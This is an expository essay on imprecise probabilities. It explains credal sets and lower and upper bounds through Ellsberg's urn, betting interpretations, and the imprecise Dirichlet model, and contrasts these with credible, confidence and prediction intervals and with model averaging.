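# Imprecise Probabilities as Sets of Models, and How They Differ from Single-Model Uncertainty Bounds

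## From one probability distribution to a set of them

An imprecise probability represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Each event then has a lower and an upper probability, which are the lowest and highest values that any distribution in the set gives it. Statisticians, engineers, economists, computer scientists and philosophers use the idea, mostly where data are scarce, experts disagree, or nobody knows how two risks are connected. Many Bayesians reject it. They treat probability as degree of belief, and on the orthodox version of their view, a rational person's uncertainty can always be represented by one distribution.

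### One distribution

Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in a proportion that nobody has disclosed. Someone is about to draw one marble without looking. (The urn comes from a 1961 paper by the economist Daniel Ellsberg and owes its fame to the puzzling way people bet on it.)

An event is any collection of outcomes, such as "blue", "blue or yellow" or "not red". A probability distribution assigns each outcome a number no smaller than 0, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the numbers assigned to its outcomes, so if two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A model is one complete distribution over the possible outcomes. If the urn held 20 blue and 40 yellow marbles, the right model would give red 3/9, blue 2/9 and yellow 4/9.

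The expected value of a bet is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If a ticket pays $9 on red, $3 on blue and nothing on yellow, its expected value with 20 blue marbles is 9 × 3/9 + 3 × 2/9, or about $3.67.

Evidence changes a model by conditioning, which means throwing out the outcomes that the evidence excludes and rescaling the rest so that they add to 1 again:

p(X given E) = p(X and E) / p(E)

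Suppose a friend looks at the marble and truthfully says it isn't yellow. That leaves 50 possible marbles, 30 of them red, so the probability of red rises from 1/3 (the prior) to 3/5 (the posterior). Bayes' rule is the same calculation rearranged: p(X given E) = p(E given X) × p(X) / p(E), which here is 1 × 1/3 divided by 5/9. It is useful because people often know how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and want to know how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence.

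In philosophy, a credence is a probability that expresses someone's degree of belief. A person whose credences all come from a single distribution has precise probabilities.

### A set and its bounds

The figure of 20 blue marbles was an invention. The description of the urn fits 61 different contents, from no blue marbles to sixty. Someone who wants one model has to choose among them or average over them, and the obvious choice by symmetry is 30 blue and 30 yellow. The alternative is to keep every model that fits. Each gives red 1/3, blue some value b, and yellow 2/3 − b, and b can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. (The marble counts allow only steps of 1/90. Filling in the gaps does not affect the bounds.)

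A set of probability distributions is called a credal set, though some philosophers call it a representor. Erik Quaeghebeur's lecture course *Imprecise probability foundations* (2026) defines it with only two axioms: every member must be a probability distribution, and there must be at least one member. A set with exactly one member is an ordinary precise probability. At the other extreme, the vacuous set contains every distribution and represents complete ignorance.

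The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any model in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Lower and upper expected values work in the same way for bets. (Where the values creep towards a limit without reaching it, the limit serves as the bound.) For the urn:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
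| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or blue | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |

The ticket that pays $9 on red and $3 on blue has expected value 3 + 3b, so its bounds are $3 and $5. The set puts no weights on its members, so $4 is no better an answer than $3.10. These bounds therefore differ in kind from a credible interval, which comes from a single posterior distribution.

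One relation saves half the work:

upper(X) = 1 − lower(not X)

Within any one model, p(X) and p(not X) add to 1, so the model that makes X most probable also makes "not X" least probable. The upper probability of blue is 2/3 because the lower probability of "red or yellow" is 1/3.

### Why the bounds do not add up, and what they leave out

Unlike probabilities in a single model, the lower probabilities of exclusive events need not add. The lower probabilities of red, blue and yellow sum to 1/3 + 0 + 0 = 1/3, and the upper probabilities sum to 5/3, although one of the three colours is certain to turn up. The sums differ from 1 because they combine numbers from different models. Blue has probability 0 only in the model with sixty yellow marbles, and yellow has probability 0 only in the model with sixty blue ones, so no model gives both probability 0. In general, if X and Y are exclusive, the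 lower probability of "X or Y" is at least the sum of their separate lower probabilities and may exceed it. For example, the lower probability of "blue or yellow" is 2/3, while the separate lower probabilities of blue and yellow sum to 0.

This is also why a list of intervals is a poor substitute for the set. If we knew only that blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, "blue or yellow" could have any probability from 0 to 1. In the set it has exactly 2/3, because whenever blue's probability is higher in one model than in another, yellow's is lower by the same amount. Seamus Bradley makes the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) with a coin of unknown bias. Heads and tails each get bounds of 0 and 1, and these intervals omit the known fact that the two probabilities sum to 1.

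In the urn example, a careful reader could recover the lost fact, since red has probability exactly 1/3 and "blue or yellow" must therefore have probability 2/3. In other cases, even bounds on every event leave out information that can't be recovered. Joseph Halpern's *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* describes two bags, each holding 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. The first is known to hold at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles. The second is known to hold equal numbers of blue and yellow. Both bags have the same bounds on every event: blue 0 to 1/2, yellow 0 to 1/2, red 0 to 1, "red or blue" 1/2 to 1, and so on. Yet the sets of possible distributions are very different. A bet that wins $1 on blue and loses $1 on yellow has an expected value of exactly zero with the second bag, but it could be anything from minus 50 cents to plus 50 cents with the first.

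Bounds on every event carry less information than bounds on every bet, so anyone who plans further calculations should keep the set of distributions and compute bounds only at the end.

### Mixtures and extreme points

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The urn's set is convex once the gaps between whole numbers of marbles are filled in. For example, an equal average of the sixty-blue and sixty-yellow models gives each colour probability 1/3, and that distribution is in the set. The extreme points of a convex set are the members that are not averages of other members. The urn's set has two, the model with sixty blue marbles and the model with sixty yellow ones.

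An expected value is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the expected value under an average of two models is the same average of their expected values and lies between them. Checking the extreme points is therefore enough to find the bounds for any bet. In one of Quaeghebeur's exercises, the outcomes are blood groups A, B and O, with estimated probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The analyst gives this estimate a weight of two-thirds and lets the remaining third follow any distribution. The resulting set has infinitely many models but only three extreme points: (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The probability of "B or O" at these points is 1/2, 5/6 and 5/6, so its lower probability is 1/2. A bet that wins 1 on A and loses 1 on O has expected values 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2, so its lower expected value is −1/2.

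For the same reason, adding all the weighted averages of its distributions to a non-convex set never changes a bound. For example, the 61 possible urns and the continuous range between them give the same bounds for every bet on the colour of one marble.

### Bounds as prices

What does a lower probability of 0.3 mean for how a person acts? The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti answered this question for precise probabilities. On his account, a person's probability for X is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if X happens. If their prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can combine bets so that the person loses money whatever happens.

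De Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a given price must be willing to sell at it. The British statistician C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley developed a full theory without it in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In Walley's theory, the lower probability of X is the highest price a person will pay for a ticket that pays $1 if X occurs, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they will sell it. At prices in between, they neither buy nor sell. Halpern compares the lower and upper probabilities to the bid and ask prices in a stock market, which usually differ.

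Someone who prices $1 tickets using the urn's set of models will pay nothing for a ticket on blue and will not sell one for less than about 67 cents. The same holds for yellow. But they will pay up to about 67 cents for a blue ticket and a yellow ticket together, because the pair has that same value in every model.

Prices like these must still meet conditions. In Quaeghebeur's version, a person refuses any bet that loses whatever happens, accepts any bet that cannot lose, and accepts sums and positive multiples of bets they already accept. The last condition assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the one before, which is a reasonable idealisation for small stakes but a poor one for large ones.

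Two examples in Enrique Miranda's *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (2025) show how a person's betting prices can be faulty. In the first, a person offers 60 cents for a ticket on each of two events, exactly one of which must happen. Each ticket pays $1 if its event happens, so buying both costs $1.20 and returns $1, a sure loss. In the second, there are three possible outcomes, and the person offers 10, 20 and 30 cents for tickets on the first, second and third, and 60 cents for a ticket on any pair. No opponent can guarantee them a loss, but their prices are inconsistent. Buying "first or second" and "first or third" costs $1.20 and returns $1 for certain, plus another $1 if the first outcome occurs. This is equivalent to paying 20 cents for a ticket on the first outcome, so they are already willing to pay more for it than the 10 cents they offered.

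According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, a person's buying prices satisfy the conditions if and only if some credal set has exactly those prices as its lower expected values. This is the counterpart of de Finetti's result, but it rests on a weaker assumption, since nobody has to name a single fair price. Its conclusion is also slightly weaker, because several different sets can produce the same buying prices, whereas a complete list of fair prices determines one distribution.

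### Keynes, Good, Levi and Walley

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs cannot be ranked as greater, lesser or equal. He drew probabilities as points on several curved paths from impossibility to certainty, where only points on a common path can be compared. Sets of distributions behave similarly. Some models of the urn make blue more probable than red and others make it less probable, so the set does not rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* points out that it is unclear whether Keynes would have welcomed sets, because he saw a probability as a logical relation between propositions that had little to do with anyone's strength of belief.

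I.J. Good started from the judgements people can make, such as "rain is more likely than snow". In his 1962 account, a person puts these comparisons into a "black box", which contains a precise probability distribution the person cannot inspect, and gets further comparisons out. Good may not have believed that the distribution existed. He also wrote that it is often convenient to forget the inequalities between probabilities and use precise estimates, which sounds more like advice about calculation than a theory of the mind.

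The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected the black box view. His article "On Indeterminate Probabilities" (1974) and his book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) treat a set of distributions as a state of belief in its own right. Levi called the distributions in the set "permissible", meaning that a rational person may use any of them to assess expected values, and he held that a rational person often should not regard only one as permissible. He insisted that a person can lack a single probability because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one, rather than because they are muddled about their own opinions.

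Walley turned the price interpretation into a theory of statistical inference. His forerunners included Smith and Peter Williams. Williams weakened de Finetti's requirement in a 1975 paper that did not appear in a journal until 2007. Walley's book did much to popularize the name "imprecise probability" and to build the research community that has held regular conferences on the subject since 1999.

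### Three readings of a set

These writers did not all mean the same thing by a set of distributions, and three readings are worth keeping apart.

A set of distributions can represent the candidates for one true distribution that nobody has identified. In this view, which Miranda calls the epistemic interpretation, some distribution governs the experiment, and the available information only bounds it. The urn is an example because its contents are fixed but unknown. Good's black box is another, except that the hidden distribution is in a person's head.

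A set can also represent a belief that is itself indeterminate, as Levi held, rather than a precise probability that is unknown. For example, someone may weigh the evidence on whether the average temperature of the earth's surface will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 as well as anyone can, and still find that it does not favour a probability of 0.2 over 0.25.

A set can also be an incomplete description of a belief. For example, an engineer answers a few questions about a pump, and the analyst uses the set of all distributions that fit the answers. The engineer may have more definite opinions that nobody asked about. Walley thought that most sets in practice are incomplete in this sense.

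The readings differ in what would shrink the set. If the set lists candidates for a true model, inspecting the world shrinks it, as when someone empties the urn and counts its contents. If it describes a belief incompletely, asking the same person more questions shrinks it, with no new evidence or change of mind. If the belief itself is indeterminate, more questions only confirm the range, and narrowing it takes new evidence or a new judgement.

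The readings also make different predictions. If a rational person has a hidden precise credence, then at least one distribution in the set must account for all of their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Katie Steele has noted that the common pattern of bets on Ellsberg's urn fits no probability distribution. Anyone who thinks that pattern is rational therefore cannot explain it by a hidden precise credence.

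### Should a set be convex?

Levi required credal sets to be convex. He argued that someone torn between two distributions has suspended judgement between them, and that every weighted average of the two is a possible way of settling the conflict. Leaving out the averages would rule out those settlements in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Levi did not clearly explain why weighted averages, and only those, should count as settlements.

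In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), the philosopher Henry Kyburg and the computer scientist Michael Pittarelli argue against requiring the set to be convex. One of their examples is a factory that makes loaded dice. Either face 1 has probability 1/12 and face 2 has 3/12, or the other way round, and each remaining face has 1/6. The average of these two possibilities is a fair die, so a convex set that contains both must also contain a die that the factory is known not to make.

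Their other example concerns a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, with independent tosses. Two heads in a row have probability 0.01 if the bias is 0.1 and 0.25 if it is 0.5. The equal-weight average of these two models gives two heads probability 0.13, heads then tails 0.17, tails then heads 0.17, and two tails 0.53. Under this average, each toss lands heads with probability 0.30, so two heads would have probability 0.09 instead of 0.13 if the tosses were independent. Averaging therefore adds a model with dependent tosses to a set in which every original model had independent ones.

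Kyburg and Pittarelli also argue that using the averaged model costs money. Under that model, $13 is a fair price to pay for a ticket worth $100 on two heads, and $25.50 is a fair price to charge for a ticket worth $150 on heads then tails. Someone who makes both trades loses on average at every bias strictly between 0.1 and 0.5, with the worst average loss, $10, at 0.3. The average loss is zero at 0.1 and 0.5, which weakens the argument because those are the only two biases that went into the average. A person who really thought the coin had one of those two biases would expect no loss. The example does show that this average poorly represents a belief spread over the whole range.

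Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify whether the set represents candidate mechanisms or beliefs. The coin's tosses are independent whether its bias is 0.1 or 0.5, but averaging the two distributions makes them dependent. The average therefore doesn't belong in a set of candidates for the true mechanism. It does make sense as a belief, because a first head is evidence that the bias is 0.5 and should raise one's credence in a second head, here from 0.30 to about 0.43. Levi's case for convexity concerns beliefs, while the loaded-dice example concerns facts about a factory.

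Miranda remarks that researchers usually, but not always, take the set to be convex. Convex sets are easier to compute with, and the set of every distribution within some stated bounds on probabilities is always convex. A set that lists the opinions of several experts is generally not convex. Quaeghebeur pairs each model of one quantity with each model of another, treating the two quantities as independent, and the resulting set is generally not convex either, even when both original sets are. Requiring convexity doesn't change the bounds for a bet on a single draw, but it can change which action someone chooses. Kyburg and Pittarelli construct a case with two distributions and three possible actions in which one action is best under the average of the distributions but under neither distribution itself.

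## Intervals from one model and intervals from a set

A coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. Its bias is its probability of landing heads. Statisticians can put several ranges around what the ten tosses show, and these ranges bound different things:

| Range | What it bounds | After 7 heads in 10 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% credible interval | The coin's bias | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| 95% confidence interval | The coin's bias | 0.35 to 0.93 |
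| 95% prediction interval | The number of heads in the next ten tosses | 3 to 10 |
| Lower and upper probability | The probability of heads on the next toss | 0.58 to 0.75 |

All four assume that the bias stays the same from toss to toss and that no toss influences another. They differ in their other assumptions and in what the percentage refers to. Lower and upper probabilities have no such percentage.

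### Credible intervals

A credible interval needs a prior. A uniform prior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally probable before the tosses. Together with the assumption of independent tosses, it fixes one distribution over biases and results, which is a single model. A coin with bias θ has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³ of producing seven heads and three tails in any particular order. Conditioning on the tosses therefore multiplies the weight of each bias by that number and rescales the weights. Cutting the lowest and highest 2.5% off the resulting posterior leaves a 95% credible interval of 0.39 to 0.89.

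Under this model, there is a 95% probability that the bias of this particular coin lies between 0.39 and 0.89. A different prior would give a different range.

A bet on the next toss depends only on the average bias under the posterior, (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) or 0.667, and not on the width of the credible interval. After 799 heads in 1,198 tosses, the same prior would again give 0.667, but with a credible interval of 0.64 to 0.69. The extra tosses do affect other bets. For example, the probability of two heads in a row is 0.462 after the short record and 0.445 after the long one. They also affect how far the next few results would move the estimate.

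### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval uses no prior, and its percentage describes the method that produced it. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defines a 95% confidence interval as one that comes from a procedure whose intervals have a 95% probability, in repeated sampling, of containing the true value, whatever that value is. The usual "exact" method for coins gives 0.35 to 0.93 here. Whatever the coin's bias, at least 95% of the intervals this method produces from sets of ten tosses will contain it.

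That doesn't give this particular interval a 95% probability of containing the bias. Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a lost submarine. Rescuers must find the hatch, which is in the middle of a 10-metre hull, using only two bubbles that left the hull at random points along its length. The stretch between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval for the hatch, because half the time the bubbles come from opposite sides of it. But if the bubbles surface nine metres apart, the hatch is certainly between them. If they surface half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a 9.5-metre stretch, and only about 5% of such intervals contain it. With a uniform prior, the 50% credible interval covers half of the possible stretch: 0.5 metres when the bubbles are nine metres apart and 4.75 metres when they are half a metre apart.

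Many people read a confidence interval's percentage as the probability that the particular interval they are looking at contains the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found such misreadings in every group studied, including experienced researchers.

Confidence methods also depend on how the experimenter planned to collect the data. Jean-Marc Bernard's lectures *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006) give the example of a coin that lands heads eight times and tails twice. If the coin is fair, the probability of a result at least this favourable to heads is 0.055 if the plan was to toss ten times, and 0.020 if the plan was to keep tossing until the second tail. A researcher who rejects fairness below 0.05 would therefore reject it under the second plan but not the first, even though the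 tosses are the same.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval bounds a future result. Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024), in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, imagine a laboratory that tests the blood of 100 randomly chosen adults for some substance and finds a mean of 80 parts per million, with a standard deviation of 15. The laboratory plans to test 200 more. The 95% prediction interval for the second mean is 76.35 to 83.65. It is wider than the confidence interval for the population's mean, about 77.0 to 83.0, because chance affects both samples. If the laboratory repeated the pair of studies many times, 95% of its prediction intervals would contain the second mean. The method assumes that both are random samples from the same population and makes no allowance for laboratory errors.

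For the coin, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.977 to getting between 3 and 10 heads in the next ten tosses. Starting the range at 4 would lower that to 0.937, and no range has a probability of exactly 0.95 because the number of heads must be whole. Even if the bias were known to be exactly 0.7, the range would still run from 5 to 10, because the next ten tosses are random.

The same limit matters in medicine. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, consider a model that predicts a child's lung function from age, height and sex. With 237 participants, the confidence interval around a prediction would be 0.206 litres wide on average, and more data would narrow it further. But by their figures, the three predictors leave 23% of the variance in lung function unexplained, so a 95% prediction interval for one child can't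 be much narrower than 1.6 litres, however large the sample.

### Bounds from a set of priors

A uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary tosses, one head and one tail, to the record, which gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2). Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no obvious reason to split the imaginary tosses evenly. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley (1996) introduced, fixes the number of imaginary tosses, s, and allows any share of them to be heads. (A Dirichlet distribution is the standard prior for the unknown proportions of several categories, and the uniform prior for a coin is a simple case.) With s = 2, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from 7/12 to 9/12, or from 0.58 to 0.75.

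Each number between 0.58 and 0.75 is the probability of heads under one of the priors. The range says nothing about how probable it is that the bias itself lies there. In general, if an outcome has occurred a times in n trials, its bounds are

lower = a/(n + s) and upper = (a + s)/(n + s)

Before any trials, these bounds are 0 and 1. After s trials, the gap between them is 1/2, so s is the number of trials needed to halve the initial imprecision.

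Walley's own example was a bag of marbles of unknown colours. Six draws produce one red marble, and the question is the probability of red on the next draw. Worked examples on the software site R-universe reproduce the following answers. A uniform prior gives 0.200 if the possible colours are red and three others, 0.250 if the categories are just "red" and "not red", and 0.333 if they are two shades of red and one other category. These answers differ even though the evidence is the same. With s = 2, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives 0.125 to 0.375 for all three lists.

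Bernard suggests s = 1 or s = 2 and calls the choice unsettled. One argument for setting s to at least 1 is that the model then agrees with standard methods from both schools of statistics. For eight heads in ten tosses, s = 1 puts the probability that the coin does not favour heads between 0.011 and 0.055. That range includes both answers that depended on the experimenter's plan, as well as the posterior probability from a uniform prior, 0.033. For seven heads in ten, the model with s = 1 also gives the 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.93. The lower end is the 2.5% point of the posterior after adding one imaginary tail, and the upper end is the 97.5% point after adding one imaginary head.

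*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), a study of faults that disable several backup components at once, concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast when an event has never occurred. For example, after 98 trials without a failure, the upper probability of a failure in the next trial has fallen to 0.02, regardless of what the engineers know about the machine.

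On other questions the model hardly learns. In one of Bernard's cases, an event has not occurred in 100 trials, and the question is whether its chance exceeds 1 in 1,000. With s = 1, the bounds on the probability that it does are 0 and 0.905. This is reasonable, since an event with a chance of exactly 1 in 1,000 would fail to appear in 100 trials about 90% of the time, so its absence is only weak evidence on the question.

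If there is any chance, however small, that someone records a toss wrongly, the bounds on the next toss stay at 0 and 1 forever. Under a prior that puts nearly all its probability on the coin always landing heads, each recorded tail is probably a recording error. The set contains such priors arbitrarily close to certainty, so no finite record can outweigh them all. Anyone who uses the model has to assume perfect records or restrict the priors further.

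### Why the widths shrink at different rates

Suppose the record grows to 700 heads in 1,000 tosses:

| | 7 heads in 10 | 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% credible interval for the bias (uniform prior) | 0.390 to 0.891 | 0.671 to 0.728 |
| Width | 0.500 | 0.057 |
| Bounds on heads next toss (s = 2) | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
| Width | 0.167 | 0.002 |

The credible interval has width because the share of heads in n tosses varies by chance, typically differing from the bias θ by about √(θ(1 − θ)/n). A hundred times more tosses therefore make the interval roughly ten times narrower. The width of the bounds comes from the choice of prior. The two imaginary tosses make up 2/(n + 2) of the record, and a hundred times more real tosses make that share almost a hundred times smaller.

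The bounds of 0.699 to 0.701 therefore mean only that the choice among these priors now has almost no effect on the price of a bet on the next toss. They are not a range for the bias, which every prior in the set still leaves uncertain between about 0.67 and 0.73.

One interval can include both kinds of uncertainty. After seven heads in ten tosses, with s = 2, the interval from 0.31 to 0.94 has a probability of at least 0.95 under every prior in the set. It is wider than the interval from 0.39 to 0.89 that the uniform prior alone gives, because it must reach that probability under all the priors.

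### Sets without a prior

Some frequentist methods also produce sets of distributions, without using a prior. Ryan Martin's *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) reviews one family of these methods. For the coin, the method works in three steps.

First, for each candidate bias, it scores how well that bias explains each possible result, from no heads to ten. The score is the result's probability under that bias divided by its probability under the bias that fits it best. Next, it calculates the candidate's plausibility, which is the probability of a result that scores no higher than the observed one if that bias is the true one. If the coin is fair, the results that score no higher than seven heads are 0 to 3 and 7 to 10, so a bias of 0.5 has plausibility 352/1,024, or 0.344. A bias of 0.7 fits the data best and has plausibility 1. Finally, the upper probability of a hypothesis is the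 highest plausibility of any bias it allows, and the lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its opposite.

The three approaches answer the question "does this coin favour heads?" as follows:

| Method | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.887 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.726 to 0.967 |
| Martin's method | 0.656 to 1 |

Martin's bounds correspond to the credal set containing every distribution that gives each of the method's confidence sets a probability of at least its stated level, so the 95% set gets at least 0.95, the 50% set at least 0.5, and so on. Whatever the true bias is, the method is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of giving a particular false hypothesis a lower probability above 0.95.

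Martin argues that no single posterior distribution can match this guarantee when there is no prior information. The argument uses the false confidence theorem, which Michael Balch and colleagues published in 2019. Under the theorem, any method that turns data into one continuous distribution over the unknown quantity will give some false hypothesis a high probability almost every time. In Martin's simulated example, the data are noisy points from a line that crosses zero at −3, and the false hypothesis puts the crossing point above −1. In 1,000 sets of 25 data points, a standard Bayesian analysis often gave the false hypothesis a high probability.

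Bayesians can reply that the theorem concerns the worst combination of hypothesis and true value. If the prior correctly describes how often each true value comes up, hypotheses with a posterior probability of 0.95 are true 95% of the time. The theorem is therefore a real problem for analysts who use a conventional prior because they have no information, but a much smaller one for those whose prior rests on evidence. Martin limits the argument to the case of no prior information and calls that case rare in practice.

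The guarantee requires wider bounds. A method that always answered "0 to 1" would also never mislead anyone, so the guarantee is useful only if the bounds also tighten with data. Martin reviews a proof that they do. The method is as efficient as the best conventional ones in large samples under standard conditions.

Other methods make even fewer assumptions. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data*, for example, derives lower and upper probabilities for the next observation without using a prior or assuming how many categories exist.

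### When the shape of the distribution is in doubt

In the coin example, the tosses are independent and the bias is constant, so only one number is unknown. Measurements are harder because someone has to choose the shape of the distribution.

Suppose engineers know the mean and standard deviation of the daily peak load on a cable, and the cable fails if the load exceeds the mean by more than four standard deviations. They might describe the load with a normal distribution, or with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and variance. Both distributions are bell-shaped, but the t distribution has much heavier tails.

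The normal distribution gives the dangerous loads a probability of about 0.00003 a day, or one every 86 years. The t distribution gives them a probability 97 times as high, about 0.003 a day, or one every 324 days.

A 95% prediction interval doesn't show this difference. It extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean under the normal distribution and 1.84 under the t distribution, so the model in which the cable fails far more often has the narrower interval. Collecting more data within one model doesn't show the difference either. As the record grows, a credible interval for the probability of failure narrows around 0.00003 if the analyst has assumed the normal distribution and around 0.003 if the analyst has assumed the t distribution, and at least one of these intervals is wrong.

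A long record of ordinary loads will usually favour one of the shapes, so data can still help to choose between them. But the extreme loads that matter are rare. Even under the t distribution, there is about a 54% chance that 100 days pass without a load more than four standard deviations from the mean in either direction. The tail estimate therefore depends on the choice of curve.

A set of models shows the gap, but its bounds depend on what goes into the set:

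| Set of models | Lower probability of failure | Upper probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Normal and t | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| Normal, with 1% of the probability free to go anywhere | 0.00003 | 0.010 |
| Every distribution with this mean and variance | 0 | 0.059 |

The third row uses the same kind of set as Quaeghebeur's blood-group exercise, with 99% of the weight on the original model. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025) describes this method, called ε-contamination, as a way to build uncertainty into an existing model. The last row follows from a classical inequality: no distribution can put more than 1/17 of its probability four or more standard deviations above its mean. The answers range from "once in 86 years" to "perhaps once in 17 days", and the rows differ only in which models count as possible. Bounds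 from a set assume that the set contains the right model, instead of assuming that one particular model is right.

### Averaging over models

A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over models. The posterior for the coin's bias is an example, since each bias is a model of the tosses. A credal set is a set of models without weights. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, describe both as ways for a machine-learning system to represent uncertainty about its own predictions.

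Once the models have weights, they can be averaged into a single model:

p*(X) = w₁p₁(X) + w₂p₂(X) + …

Here the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the models. A simulation that picks a model at random according to the weights and then draws an outcome from it is sampling from this average. The average gives a single probability for each event and a single expected value for each bet.

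As with Kyburg and Pittarelli's coin, averaging can make independent events dependent. Suppose two valves come from the same batch, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each valve jams with probability 1/3 if the batch is good and 2/3 if it is bad, independently of the other. The average, p*, gives each valve a probability of 1/2 of jamming, but it gives both jamming a probability of (1/9 + 4/9)/2 = 5/18, instead of the 1/4 expected under independence. An engineer who saw only p* might look for a mechanical link between the valves that doesn't exist.

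The dependence still correctly describes what the engineer should believe, as it did for that coin, and ignoring it can be dangerous. If a system fails only when all ten of its valves jam, the risk under the average is about 0.0087. Averaging each valve separately and then multiplying the results gives 0.00098, which is nearly nine times too low. The engineer loses information only by passing on the average alone. Keeping the second-order distribution, with its models and weights, preserves that information and lets the engineer compute averages when needed.

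The average also has a guarantee that holds even if every model in it is wrong. An average of two equally weighted models gives whatever happens at least half the probability that the better model gave it. Picking the worse model can leave a far smaller fraction, because the better model's advantage can multiply with every new observation.

Averaging also handles the cable better than choosing a single shape. Suppose the engineers give the t distribution a weight of 10% and the normal distribution 90%. The probability of failure becomes about 0.00034 a day, more than ten times the normal distribution's figure, because the t distribution's heavy tail contributes most of the probability even at a low weight. A load exactly four standard deviations above the mean is about 16 times as probable under the t distribution as under the normal, so observing one would raise the t distribution's weight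 from 10% to about 65%.

The weakness of averaging is that the result depends on the weights but does not show how much. With a weight of 1% on the t distribution, the probability of failure is about 0.00006 a day, and with 50% it is about 0.0016, which is 25 times higher. Engineers who have good grounds for one of these weights should use it, and the average will serve them well. If they have none, a single figure such as 0.00034 does not show that an equally defensible weight would have given a very different result.

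## Whether thin evidence calls for a set of models

Engineers with no grounds for any particular weight on the t distribution could still pick a weight and average. Many philosophers think this would be a mistake even if the cable held, because the resulting number would be more definite than the engineers' evidence. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some evidence doesn't favour any one probability distribution over its close rivals.
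2. People's credences should be no more definite than their evidence warrants.
3. So people with evidence of that kind should have a credal set with more than one member.

The argument is about what evidence justifies, and it is meant to hold even for someone with unlimited computing power. Nearly everyone accepts the weaker point that people can't tell a credence of 0.8 from one of 0.8000000000000001.

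The best-known example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. A stranger in the street starts pulling things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? It is hard to find a reason for answering 54% instead of 18% or 91%, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit the evidence better. (Elga describes this reaction sympathetically but rejects it, because of how people with ranges might bet.)

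Scarce evidence doesn't always have this effect. Elga points out that people have very little evidence about whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, yet 50% is clearly the right credence. The bag has no symmetry like the one between even and odd. As with Walley's marbles, the answer from a uniform prior depends on the list of categories. It is 3/5 if the categories are "toothpaste" and "anything else", 1/2 if "jellyfish" is a separate category, and 4/7 if the two sizes of tube are separate as well. All three calculations also assume that objects come out of the bag the way marbles come out of an urn, and nobody knows whether they do.

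Some philosophers deny that evidence ever falls short in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2012 that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that real people are allowed to do without one only because their ability to calculate is limited. Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti deny that the evidence has to single out one credence. They think one person can give toothpaste 0.3 and another 0.6 without either making a mistake. Elga notes that requiring everyone to have a single distribution doesn't require everyone to have the same one. The position is consistent, but someone who holds 0.3 and admits that 0.6 is just as reasonable can't give a reason for betting as they do.

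### The cube factory

Under the principle of indifference, people with no reason to favour any possibility should spread their credence evenly over all of them. What counts as "evenly" depends on how they describe the possibilities, so the principle does not always pick out one distribution. If it did, even having no evidence would support a single distribution, and the argument for sets of models would fail at its first step.

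The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this in 1989 with a factory that makes cubes. Suppose we know only that the sides are at most 1 metre long, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less. Spreading credence evenly over side length gives 1/2. A half-metre side makes a face of a quarter of a square metre, so spreading credence evenly over face area gives 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8.

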